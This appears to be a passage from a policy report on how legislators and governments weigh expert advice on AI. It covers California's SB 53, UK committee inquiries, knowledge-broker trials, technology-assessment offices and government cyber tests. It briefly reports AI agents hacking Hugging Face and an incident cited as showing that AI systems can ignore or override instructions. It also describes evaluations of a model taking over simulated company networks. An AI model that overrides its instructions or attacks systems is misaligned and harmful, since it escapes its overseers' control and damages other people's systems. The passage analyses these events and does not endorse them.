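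The group based much of its argument on historical cases. It cited the early internet to argue that choices made at the start are hard to reverse, and consumer products and energy to argue that governments should use industry's expertise but check its claims independently. Such comparisons can reveal problems that a benchmark would miss, but the lesson depends heavily on who picks the cases. A group that started with industries where early rules kept out new competitors might have recommended waiting.

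On the question that had divided the letter writers, how likely severe harms are, Bommasani and colleagues noted only that experts disagree. They took no position on any bill and recommended measures that would produce more information, on the principle of "trust but verify".

### From the report to SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 clearly reflects the working group's ideas, but many of them were already in the bill he vetoed.

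| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Working group (2025) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Required | Recommended more disclosure of safety practices | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Recommended | Included |
| Outside assessment | Yearly audit | Recommended, with legal protection for evaluators | No audit, but developers must disclose what part outsiders played |
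| Duty of care to prevent disasters | Included | Not among its principles | Not included |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not among its principles | Not required |
| Models covered | By computing power and training cost | Thresholds that suit the rule's purpose and can change | By computing power, with yearly review and extra duties for large companies |

The table suggests that the group did not invent the compromise. Its report mostly gave expert backing to SB 1047's disclosure requirements and left out the part that held developers responsible for preventing disasters. Wiener had also introduced an early version of SB 53, with protection for whistleblowers, before the group published its draft. The report's larger contribution was probably to make the surviving measures respectable to a governor who had asked for evidence. The group's support for outside assessment had less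 effect, since the law requires no audit.

Both sides could accept SB 53 without changing their views of the danger. The bill gave people who feared catastrophe early information about it and spared those who doubted it the liability that had worried Li. SB 53 thus resembles the policies discussed earlier that impose little burden. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but Leading the Future still campaigned for a national law that would override state laws.

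Newsom's complaint about size looks partly right. When Bommasani and colleagues listed the leading frontier models of March 2025, they included Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a fairly small model, and DeepSeek's R1, whose developer claimed unusually low training costs. A threshold of $100 million might have missed both. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from OpenAI, one of the large developers SB 1047 mainly targeted. The veto also left California without disclosure rules, which nearly everyone came to accept, until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, more than a year later.

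### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. It reached a very different conclusion from the Lords committee about whether new laws were needed.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from campaigners on 29 October. Its *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) lists Amnesty International UK, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and Glitch, a charity that works against online abuse. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reported that expert witnesses expected the government's approach to fail. The committee later heard from lawyers, regulators, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the minister for AI. At the last session, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the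 UK*, the companies told members they would welcome more consistent global standards.

The regulators were less enthusiastic about new law than the campaigners were. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. Witnesses from three of them warned in February 2026 that legal powers alone couldn't deal with the harms, and the discussion turned to funding and closer cooperation (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). One of the three, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*).

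The committee nevertheless concluded in September 2026 that existing law was not fit for purpose, and called for an AI bill and a single oversight body with strong powers. This conclusion conflicts less with the regulator's statement than it seems to. The regulator was speaking about privacy, and a surmountable challenge can still be badly managed. The committee was judging all the law on AI, including the law on discrimination and on people's ability to contest a decision that a computer had helped to make.

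The Joint Committee on Human Rights also relied mainly on reasons that its members could check by reading statutes, without deciding which computer scientist to trust. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British law mostly applies to whoever uses an AI system, rather than to whoever designs it. Regulators can't test a system before its release or block the release of a dangerous one. Like the California group, the committee found grounds for action that didn't depend on the probability of extinction.

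Legislators had to rely more on witnesses on the question of how AI behaves. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes testimony that nobody can fully understand or predict large language models, and that some have behaved in disturbing ways. The committee also used OpenAI's July 2026 security incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. One case can prove that this is possible, but it can't show how often it happens. The final hearing was in February, so members could not question a witness in public about what the incident meant.

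The two British committees also disagreed about how to use regulators. The Lords thought broad legislation on language models premature and wanted existing regulators to have more staff and common powers. Their own survey had found that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists and no specialists in governing AI. The Joint Committee could reasonably have read such figures as a case for one well-staffed body. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that a central body might know too little about how hospitals or law firms use AI, and that a new law would take too long to deal with immediate risks.

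It is too early to judge the recommendations by their results. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments. Privacy International has a stake in the outcome, since it gave evidence to the inquiry and wants the bill.

### What the published reasons leave out

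Members of these bodies may have had reasons for their decisions other than the ones they published. Lord Alton, who chaired the Joint Committee's hearings, writes in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) that he quoted warnings about existential threats from Hinton and the physicist Stephen Hawking to put the inquiry in context. He may have held a view before he heard the witnesses, as most legislators presumably do on most subjects. The transcripts cannot show how much the evidence changed his view, and motivated reasoning could have affected which witnesses he and his colleagues found convincing.

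Newsom's veto is even harder to interpret. He may have sincerely thought that the bill used the wrong threshold. But he also governed a state whose economy depends heavily on technology companies, and Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats had publicly opposed the bill. A governor worried mainly about the industry or his party would probably have written much the same veto message, because a technical objection offends fewer people than an economic one. The message is therefore very weak evidence of his motives.

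Dario Amodei's essay is unlikely to have influenced the Joint Committee's findings, although the committee published its report two days after the essay helped to set off the dispute in Washington, and LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* covered the two together. A dozen politicians can hardly have written and agreed on a long report in a weekend. The essay may, however, have drawn more attention to the findings.

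The three cases also cannot isolate the effect of expert advice. The Lords committee and the Joint Committee heard different witnesses, but they also had different members and remits, and they reported more than two years apart, one before the Hugging Face attack and one after. Any of these differences could explain why one thought broad legislation premature and the other thought it urgent. In California, nobody can know what Newsom would have signed if he had not convened the group.

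Parliament could learn more from its next inquiry with little extra work. Each member would privately write down, before the first hearing and again after the last, how likely they thought some stated harm was and which policy they favoured. Comparing the answers would show whether members had changed their minds during the inquiry. If the clerks also drew lots to decide which experts spoke first, researchers could, over enough inquiries, begin to separate the effect of the testimony from everything else that happened during the inquiries.

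## Do knowledge brokers improve officials' use of research?

Few officials can spend months questioning 41 witnesses about AI, as the Lords committee did. Many rely instead on knowledge brokers, people or organisations that select, summarise or explain other people's research. A broker might be a newsletter editor, a university office that answers legislators' questions, or a trainer who visits a ministry. Brokers influence what officials read, whether they are honest brokers in Pielke's sense or advocates.

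### What a broker does

Suppose a legislator's aide asks a broker whether chatbots help amateurs make biological weapons. The broker's first job is to turn this into a question that research can answer. *Does knowledge brokering improve the quality of rapid review proposals?* describes how brokers at the Sax Institute in Australia do this before anyone commissions a review. Here, someone has to decide whether to compare a new model with a search engine or with last year's model. Deciding early avoids a lot of irrelevant reading, but a broker who chooses the comparison without telling the aide has already influenced the result.

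The broker then searches for research, which saves the aide time. A broker who searches only academic journals will miss most of what AI labs publish, and one who asks friends for suggestions will mostly find work those friends admire.

Brokers also select which research an aide sees. A good broker notices when three reports rest on the same METR measurements and tells the aide to count them as one source of evidence. If the broker is biased, the aide gets only the studies that support the broker's favoured conclusion and can't see what is missing.

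Appraisal, or judging how good each study is, could help officials who treat a focus group and a randomised trial as equally convincing. But a broker who marks down everything except trials will label nearly all the research on losing control of AI "low quality", since nobody can run a trial of that. An aide who sees the label might not realise that experts disagree about whether the standard is appropriate.

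A broker who summarises research removes the jargon but can also introduce value judgements. For example, "The evidence does not yet justify restrictions" combines a finding with an opinion about how much proof a government should demand before it acts, though it sounds like a finding alone.

Finally, brokers explain the research and introduce officials to the people who did it. *A description of a knowledge broker role* (Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues, 2009) treats linking researchers with users as a central part of the job. Officials can then ask the researchers questions that a brief didn't answer. But if a broker always calls the same few researchers, the office may come to depend on them and have nobody who knows enough to correct their mistakes.

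### Four studies from one side and one from the other

A broker can mislead an official without misreporting any study. Suppose ten independent studies examine whether a chatbot helps amateurs plan an attack. Five find that it does and five that it doesn't, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of its finding. An official who initially thinks it 50% likely that the chatbot helps, and who reads all ten studies, will multiply the odds by 2⁵, divide them by 2⁵, and finish at 50%.

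Suppose the broker has room for only five studies and passes on four that found a danger and one that didn't. The odds become 2⁴ ÷ 2, or 8 to 1, so a reader who trusts the broker will end up 89% confident that the danger is real.

False balance causes the opposite problem. If nine of the ten studies had found a danger, the full evidence would give odds of 2⁹ ÷ 2, or 256 to 1, that the danger is real, a probability of 99.6%. A broker who described one study from each side to look fair would leave the reader at 50%.

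Published selection rules would expose both errors. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016) followed such rules in their review, *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*. They published their plan in advance, and two people independently screened the search results. They found 10,113 references, read 54 documents in full and included six trials. A broker who worked like this would tell the aide that ten studies met the rules and that the brief described five. The aide could then ask why four of the five missing studies had found no danger.

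The uneven split might be due to chance. If the broker had picked five of the ten studies at random, the split would be at least as lopsided as four to one about 21% of the time, so one uneven brief is weak evidence of bias. But random picks would lean that far towards danger in three such briefs in a row only about 0.1% of the time, so an office that kept its old briefs could eventually detect a biased broker.

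A broker can also write rules for which studies to include that produce the answer the broker wants. For example, a broker who knows that most of the reassuring studies are preprints could exclude those by admitting only peer-reviewed work. Publishing the rules before the search makes this harder, but a broker who already knows the field can still guess which studies a rule will exclude.

### Brokers in Congress

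The best-known American trial tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a service that matches legislators with researchers. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. Staff trained in policy work asked the offices in one group what they needed to know about children and families, then arranged meetings with suitable researchers. The other offices received publicly available research materials. Crowley and colleagues also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the service or to ordinary training in dealing with policymakers.

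After about six months, Crowley and colleagues surveyed congressional staff about three uses of research. Offices in the programme valued research 7% more for understanding issues, but no more for designing policies or defending positions they already held. The 7% difference had a p-value of 0.04, which is fairly weak evidence when researchers test three outcomes. If the programme did nothing and the tests were independent, at least one of the three would have a p-value this low about 12% of the time.

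Journalists tend to quote the result about bills. In the first six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. The number of offices that introduced at least one bill with such language was 23.3% higher in the programme group than in the control group. This figure counts each office once, however many of these bills it introduced, so it doesn't measure the difference in the number of bills. Offices in the two groups were equally likely to introduce at least one bill on children and families.

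In the trial, a bill could count as using research if it cited a study or called for a new one. Congressional staff might have asked for a study because they learned from the researchers that a problem was more complicated than they thought, or they might have added a supportive statistic to a bill they had already planned. The trial can't distinguish between these cases, and it would have counted a bill with four one-sided citations as a success.

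The service also starts with what legislators already care about, as one of its developers explains in Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*. This is a sensible way to help a busy office. But a legislator who has never thought about AI systems escaping human control won't list it as a priority, so a broker who only answers requests will never bring it up.

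Some of the same researchers later tried a cheaper approach on a larger scale. For *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023), Scott, Collier and colleagues emailed fact sheets to 3,034 state legislators' offices during the Covid-19 pandemic and used 1,016 others as a control group. Each office received up to 75 emails over about a year. The emails came in the name of the researchers who wrote the fact sheets, and legislators could reply directly to those researchers.

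Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more social media posts about Covid-19 that contained research language. Posts with technical terms rose by 67%, while posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%. Software identified the posts by looking for phrases such as "data shows", so a post could count whether or not the claim that followed was true. The trial is good evidence that emails from researchers can change how legislators talk, but it doesn't show that the legislators understood the pandemic better.

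Other experiments have found effects on decisions. Scott and colleagues cite one in which a non-partisan briefing made legislators 60% more likely to support a bill, and a short session on research led some Brazilian mayors to send taxpayers reminder letters. These results show that the people who give briefings can influence decisions, but not that officials would have resisted a briefing that was wrong.

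### Brokers in Canadian health departments

The main trial of a dedicated broker is older, and its results are less encouraging. For *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange* (2009), Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues recruited 108 of Canada's 141 public health departments, which were all supposed to help children keep a healthy weight. They assigned 36 departments to each of three groups:

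- The first group had access to an online registry of research reviews.
- The second also received seven weekly emails, each linking to a good review on children's weight and a short summary.
- The third had the registry, the emails and a broker, who contacted them at least monthly, offered a visit and ran workshops.

Staff rated how much research had informed a recent decision, on a scale from one to seven, before and after the year of help. The ratings rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Dobbins and colleagues admit that this question may have been too vague to get reliable answers.

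Their second measure was more concrete. They drew up a list of 11 policies and programmes that good reviews supported, then counted how many each department had in place. Combining their estimates gives these averages:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 6.5 | 6.2 | −0.3 |
| Registry and emails | 5.5 | 6.9 | +1.4 |
| Registry, emails and broker | 6.5 | 6.1 | −0.5 |

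The emails seem to have worked, and adding a broker seems to have cancelled their benefit. But the email group started with about one programme fewer than the others, so part of its gain may be a return to normal after a start that was low by chance. It finished less than one programme ahead of the registry group.

The one full-time broker also had to serve all 30 English-speaking departments, which left fewer than eight working days a year for each. About 15% of the departments in the broker group never engaged with the service, and about another 15% engaged with it only a little.

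The averages hide that results varied with how much a department already valued research. In departments that placed little value on it, the broker group improved the most. In those that already valued it, the email group improved a great deal and the broker group got slightly worse. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that keen departments mainly lack time, which an email can save, while reluctant ones need someone to show them why research matters. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on small subgroups and nobody seems to have repeated the trial.

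They also suggest that a broker may have led some keen departments to reconsider their programmes. If so, the count would record a careful decision to drop an unsuitable programme as a failure, and would give the top score to a department that adopted all 11 without asking whether they suited local children.

### One trial, several reviews

The systematic reviews on brokers depend heavily on this Canadian trial, although reviews should generally give a more reliable answer than any single trial. *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health* covers five randomised trials and finds a difference in practice between groups only in the Canadian trial. The article on the Sax Institute found only one study of how brokers affect policymakers' use of research, and its description of that study matches the Canadian trial. Petkovic and colleagues also include the trial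 among their six studies.

*Assessing the impact of knowledge communication and dissemination strategies* is an overview of systematic reviews, so it is a step further from the evidence. It repeats, from an earlier review, a statement by Dobbins and colleagues that access to an online registry had no apparent impact. The trial can't really support that statement, because every department had access to the registry and there was no group without it for comparison. The departments that had only the registry even rated their use of research higher at the end than at the start.

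Most of the relevant evidence comes from one trial with an underpowered broker and no control group without a registry. An official who received all these publications might wrongly conclude that research had repeatedly shown brokers and registries to be useless.

*Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers* covers a wider range of healthcare evidence from 22 studies, but most of it is qualitative, such as interviews. Interviews can explain how brokers win people's trust, but they can't show what officials would have decided without a broker.

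### What a policy brief changes

Many brokers never meet the officials they serve and only send them a short document. For *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012), Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues invited more than 75,000 people on development mailing lists to take part in an experiment, and 807 signed up. About 60% of those who signed up worked for aid organisations or charities and 20% were academics, so the results may not apply to legislators.

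The brief summarised a systematic review of farming projects meant to improve children's nutrition. The review found little or no effect on nutrition, but described the underlying studies as too weak to settle the matter. One group received only the brief. A second also received an opinion piece by a named expert, and a third received the brief with the same piece credited to an unnamed researcher. A control group read a brief on another subject.

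Participants rated the strength of the evidence for each kind of project from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong). Beynon and colleagues thought the review supported a rating of 1 for crops bred to contain more nutrients and 2 for home gardens. This lets us check how close readers of the brief came to those ratings:

| Project | Rating the review supported | Readers with no earlier opinion | Readers with an earlier opinion |
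|---|---|---|---|
| More nutritious crops | 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 (down from 2.7) |
| Home gardens | 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 (down from 2.9) |

People who had no opinion before reading ended up closer to the review than people who already had one. Those with an existing opinion moved only slightly, and a stricter comparison with the control group showed no significant effect on average ratings. But the brief clearly helped people form an opinion about the evidence. The share who had one rose by 11 to 27 percentage points more than in the control group, depending on the project.

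Readers with the strongest faith in the projects rated the brief more highly than other readers did, even though it contradicted them, but they kept their opinions. A broker who judges a brief by readers' ratings could therefore badly misjudge its effect on their beliefs. Adding the expert's opinion, whether or not the expert was named, also did little to change beliefs, though it had some effect on what readers said they would do with the brief.

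Only half the participants answered the first survey after reading, and only 29% were left after three months, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted. *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013) is a journal article about the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second trial. Petkovic and colleagues, who include that article in their review, found that summaries made little or no difference to officials' knowledge, beliefs or use of research, but were probably easier to understand than full reviews.

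### Did anyone measure better judgement?

None of these trials tested whether a broker helps officials reach an accurate conclusion when competent experts contradict each other. The Canadian departments had no dispute to resolve, because the reviews they received led to a single list of recommended programmes. The American trials counted words and bills rather than assessing the accuracy of conclusions. The policy brief experiment came closest, because it compared readers' opinions with an outside standard. But that standard was a single review co-written by one of the researchers, so readers scored well if they agreed with him.

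Researchers could test officials' accuracy on questions that will soon have answers. For example, they could give officials two rival forecasts of how AI systems will score on a new cybersecurity test in six months. Some officials would read only the forecasts, some would also get a balanced brief, and some would also get a brief as lopsided as the four-to-one example. Once the scores came in, the researchers could see which group had predicted them best. They could also ask officials how useful they had found their brief. If officials rated the lopsided brief just as useful as the balanced one, a government could learn very little from brokers' satisfaction surveys.

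### Who brokers research on AI?

AI policy needs people to do this work. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers to a single AI conference that year, while few reputable bodies combine such research for policymakers. Medicine has the established GRADE system for rating evidence, but AI policy has nothing as mature. Even the *International AI Safety Report* relies on its authors to judge whether a source is original, influential and open about its methods.

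In practice, officials have a mixture of newsletters, databases and training programmes, which differ in who runs them and how they choose their material:

| Broker | Who is behind it | How material gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Import AI, a newsletter | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | Clark chooses |
| AI Safety Newsletter | Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | Its editors choose |
| Transformer, a news site and newsletter | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute | Its editors choose |
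| AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton | They mostly publish their own analysis |
| AI Risk Repository, a database | Researchers at MIT | They extract risks from published classifications, found through a documented search |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Editors review reports of harm, many of them from the news |
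| Horizon Institute for Public Service, a fellowship programme | A non-profit with major funding from Open Philanthropy | It selects fellows to work in government offices |

Newsletters resemble the weekly emails in the Canadian trial but are less tailored to what an office is deciding, so they may suit a legislator's office that already follows AI closely and mainly lacks time. Their weakness is that editors don't list the studies they reject. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, so the center's newsletter will probably cover some arguments more fully than others.

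Reading a second newsletter helps only if it leans a different way. Suppose the first describes four studies that found a danger and one that didn't, raising a reader's confidence that the danger is real from 50% to 89%. A second with the opposite selection would bring the reader back to 50%. If the second repeated the same five studies and the reader didn't notice, confidence would rise to 98%. An office that reads the AI Safety Newsletter would therefore probably learn more by adding Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter than by adding another from people who expect catastrophe.

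The databases have clearer rules, but it is easy to expect too much of them. The AI Risk Repository records which risks people have written about, so a risk that appears in 20 classifications isn't necessarily more likely than one that appears in two. The AI Incident Database misses harms that never became public and can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Neither works like the Canadian registry, where two reviewers scored each review out of ten and treated only those scoring at least seven as good enough to guide policy.

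Fellows are the closest equivalent to a broker who works with one office. A fellow can find out what a legislator needs, answer questions within the hour and point out that two reports use the same data. The Canadian results suggest that this could help most in offices with little interest in research, although a full-time fellow gives an office far more attention than that trial's broker could. Having a fellow also makes an office more likely to depend on one source of advice, especially if the fellow's funder supports many of the groups whose reports the office receives.

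These brokers may have the most influence on officials who know little about AI. In the policy brief experiment, readers who started without an opinion ended up with views closest to the brief's. If the same is true of AI, the first broker to reach an official could have a large effect, and a later one with better evidence might struggle to undo it. An office that is new to the subject should therefore ask two people who disagree to give its first briefing, and ask each which studies the other would have included.

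## Can governments rely on their own advisers and tests instead?

Officials who distrust outside brokers can turn to experts the government employs. American legislators wanted such experts long before they worried about AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that congressional committees too often took advice from the scientists who had thought of a programme and would spend the money on it. A legislator who asks an AI lab about the dangers of its own models is in much the same position.

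### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. A committee chair could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. OTA's staff then gathered evidence with help from contractors and outside experts. They set out the options without recommending any, because Congress wanted what Pielke calls an honest broker.

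The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 publications in 23 years, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Both supporters and critics complained that it was slow. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes made its decision by then. An assessment of frontier AI that took 18 months would mostly describe obsolete models.

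The office also had to judge a dispute in which experts had strong political loyalties. In the 1980s the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a sceptical OTA study of President Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality control but accused at least one OTA division of setting out to discredit the shield. Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, questioned the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three other analysts to review the study, and they commended it, but Heritage said they were also unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, said OTA had simply seen that the shield wouldn't work as claimed.

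A legislator who couldn't judge the physics still had to decide whether to trust the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), as with any other expert. OTA was a better source than a contractor because it had no commercial interest in the answer, but Republicans doubted that its staff were neutral despite its balanced board. A new office that took a position on whether AI might escape human control would probably face the same suspicion.

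Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the following year. OTA cost about $22 million a year, and *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the saving largely symbolic. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of OTA's budget, admitted that the office had done a good job but said other agencies could do the same work. An encyclopedia article, *Office of Technology Assessment*, argues that OTA's neutrality made it harder to defend, because an agency that only supplied objective information looked much like the Congressional Research Service.

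Later events don't support Packard, since much of OTA's work seems to have stopped. Congress at first requested more studies from the National Academies, a non-profit scientific body, but requests soon fell back to their old level. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which mainly audits federal agencies for Congress, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, or fewer than one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 publications a year, though many were short.

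Nobody seems to have measured whether Congress made worse laws without OTA. The case for the office rests on testimony from legislators who used it and people who worked there, but other legislators testified that its reports sat unused in a warehouse.

### GAO's technology team

GAO set up a much larger science and technology team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected that the team would have 175 staff in 2025, up from 49. The team still writes long assessments, but it also writes two-page summaries in about three months and answers some questions within a day, which addresses the old complaint about speed well. During 2023 and 2024, GAO's experts commented on 17 draft bills. They also advised one committee's staff for six months on several important AI bills.

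GAO has given less help on the disputes that divide AI experts most. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) listed 44 technology assessments that GAO had finished or started since 2019. Eight have AI in the title and cover subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and flood forecasting. No title mentions loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

The closest example is GAO's 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment, which Senators Ed Markey and Gary Peters had requested nearly two years earlier. GAO concluded that the benefits and risks were unclear and that estimates varied widely because data were missing. When the assessment came out, Markey said in his office's *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* that it confirmed "what we have known to be true", meaning that AI does real harm to the climate and to communities.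 A senator who had expected little harm could have quoted the passage about uncertainty just as readily.

By early 2025, agencies had carried out 94 of the 210 recommendations for better programme management that GAO's technology team had made in audits since 2019. But GAO publishes no comparable figure for whether its technology assessments serve their purpose of helping legislators understand disputed subjects.

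Legislators can also punish an adviser they dislike. ArcaMax reported that members of the House tried in 2025 to cut GAO's funding nearly in half. They failed, but even under its own budget request GAO would have about 10% fewer staff in 2027 than at the end of the 2024 budget year. The Center for Study of Responsive Law warned in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* that deep cuts could end technology assessment at GAO. The group wants Congress to revive OTA, so it has a reason to stress how fragile OTA's replacement at GAO is.

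### The German and British offices

The German parliament gives opposition parties more control over its technology office, known as TAB. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have run TAB since 1990, according to EPTA, a network of such offices. Any committee or parliamentary group can propose a subject. TAB's *The Rapporteurs group TA* explains that a panel with one member from each group then prepares every decision by consensus, from commissioning a study to approving the final text. A party that has approved a study can't easily dismiss it as its opponents' work, but the consensus rule might also let one party block a study of a question it finds awkward.

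TAB has shown that a parliamentary office can keep up with AI. On 10 February 2023, the research committee asked it to study ChatGPT, then about ten weeks old. *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) was published ten weeks later, on 21 April. It covered uses in business, health care, law and education, and risks such as misuse and discrimination. According to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023), it was meant to identify questions for lawmakers rather than to rule on which experts were right. Five days after publication, the committee used it as the basis for a public hearing with outside experts. TAB has since made short studies a regular part of its work.

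The evidence that TAB helps members judge AI better is again testimony. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* mentions the "highest accolade" that parliamentarians give the office, but this comes from an entry that reads as if TAB wrote it.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, or POST, mostly writes short briefings for members of both houses. Its staff interview people with different views and send drafts to outside reviewers. POST published a briefing on the policy implications of AI in January 2024, a few weeks before the Lords committee reported. Members can learn from a few pages what experts disagree about, but a briefing that short has little room to examine the evidence on each side.

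### Borrowed experts

A parliamentary office has hundreds of members to serve, so a legislator who works on AI may want an expert in their own office. The Horizon fellowship places people with expertise in technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career staff who already work for Congress or the administration, so an office gains expertise without adding an employee.

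Donors pay for much of this. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of Horizon, and TechCongress and the Foundation for American Innovation also depend on outside money. The foundation co-sponsors a network that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

Critics say that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. These links can affect a fellow's advice even if donors give no instructions. If a programme mostly selects people who expect AI to be catastrophic, or people who expect it to be harmless, offices will hear that view from someone they regard as a colleague. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI lab afterwards also has a reason to avoid offending AI labs.

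The usual reply is that Congress would otherwise depend on the companies. Transformer describes how company-sponsored briefings fill the gap when legislators lack technical knowledge. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but sells the chips whose export Congress wants to regulate. A fellow can stay after the company's experts leave and explain what they didn't mention.

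That is a strong argument for a fellow over a company briefing, but Congress could also hire its own staff. Kevin Kosar, who thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, asks why it relies on the private sector for "brain power" instead. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern OTA would cost close to $100 million a year, or about $187,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress. Kosar says members are reluctant because voters already think Congress has too many staff.

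The British government has gone further in paying for experts by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. It also runs fellowships that bring people from industry into government for a year. These raise the same worry about future employers as the American fellowships.

Supporters and critics of fellowships both argue from experience and anecdote. Nobody seems to have compared offices that received a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. In the meantime, an office could ask its fellow to stay out of decisions that affect a funder or a likely employer, though that might rule out most of the job for a fellow who hopes to join an AI lab.

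### What a government can find out by testing

In some disputes about AI, officials don't have to trust an adviser's opinion, because somebody can run a test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and people disagreed about whether its hacking ability was a real advance. The AI Security Institute had early access to the model. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the institute had given earlier models the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare the models fairly.

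The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network it had built, called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished all 32 in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had ever finished. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

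Anthropic's model took over the network three times, so officials who suspected the company of exaggerating to advertise the model no longer had to guess at its motives to judge its claim.

Three successes are enough to disprove a claim that no AI can carry out such an attack, but too few to show how often the model would succeed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in six out of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. Results on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement, because the first version had failed to complete it and the newer one completed it in three out of ten attempts.

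A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. The Cooling Tower test includes industrial control equipment, but the first version of the model got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching it, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack such equipment. The institute also expected the model to do better with more tokens. AI completed Cooling Tower soon afterward, so an official who had written in a brief that it couldn't would have had to correct the brief.

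The simulations were also easier than many real targets. The researchers told the model to attack, gave it access to a network that nobody was defending, and didn't penalize it for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few months later, which suggests that AI hacking isn't confined to simulations. But those were different models in different circumstances, so the attack is only a rough check on the institute's test.

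Testing helps much less with other parts of the argument over AI:

| Dispute | What a test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can this model take over a weakly defended network? | Whether it did, and in how many attempts | Whether it could beat active defenders |
| Does it add to the danger from earlier models? | How much further it gets on the same task | How many criminals would use it, and against whom |
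| Will AI outperform professionals in nearly every occupation by 2050? | What AI can do now and how fast its scores are rising | Whether the trend will last, and whether scores carry over to real work |
| Should the government restrict the model? | Some of the harm it could do | How much benefit to give up in order to prevent the harm |

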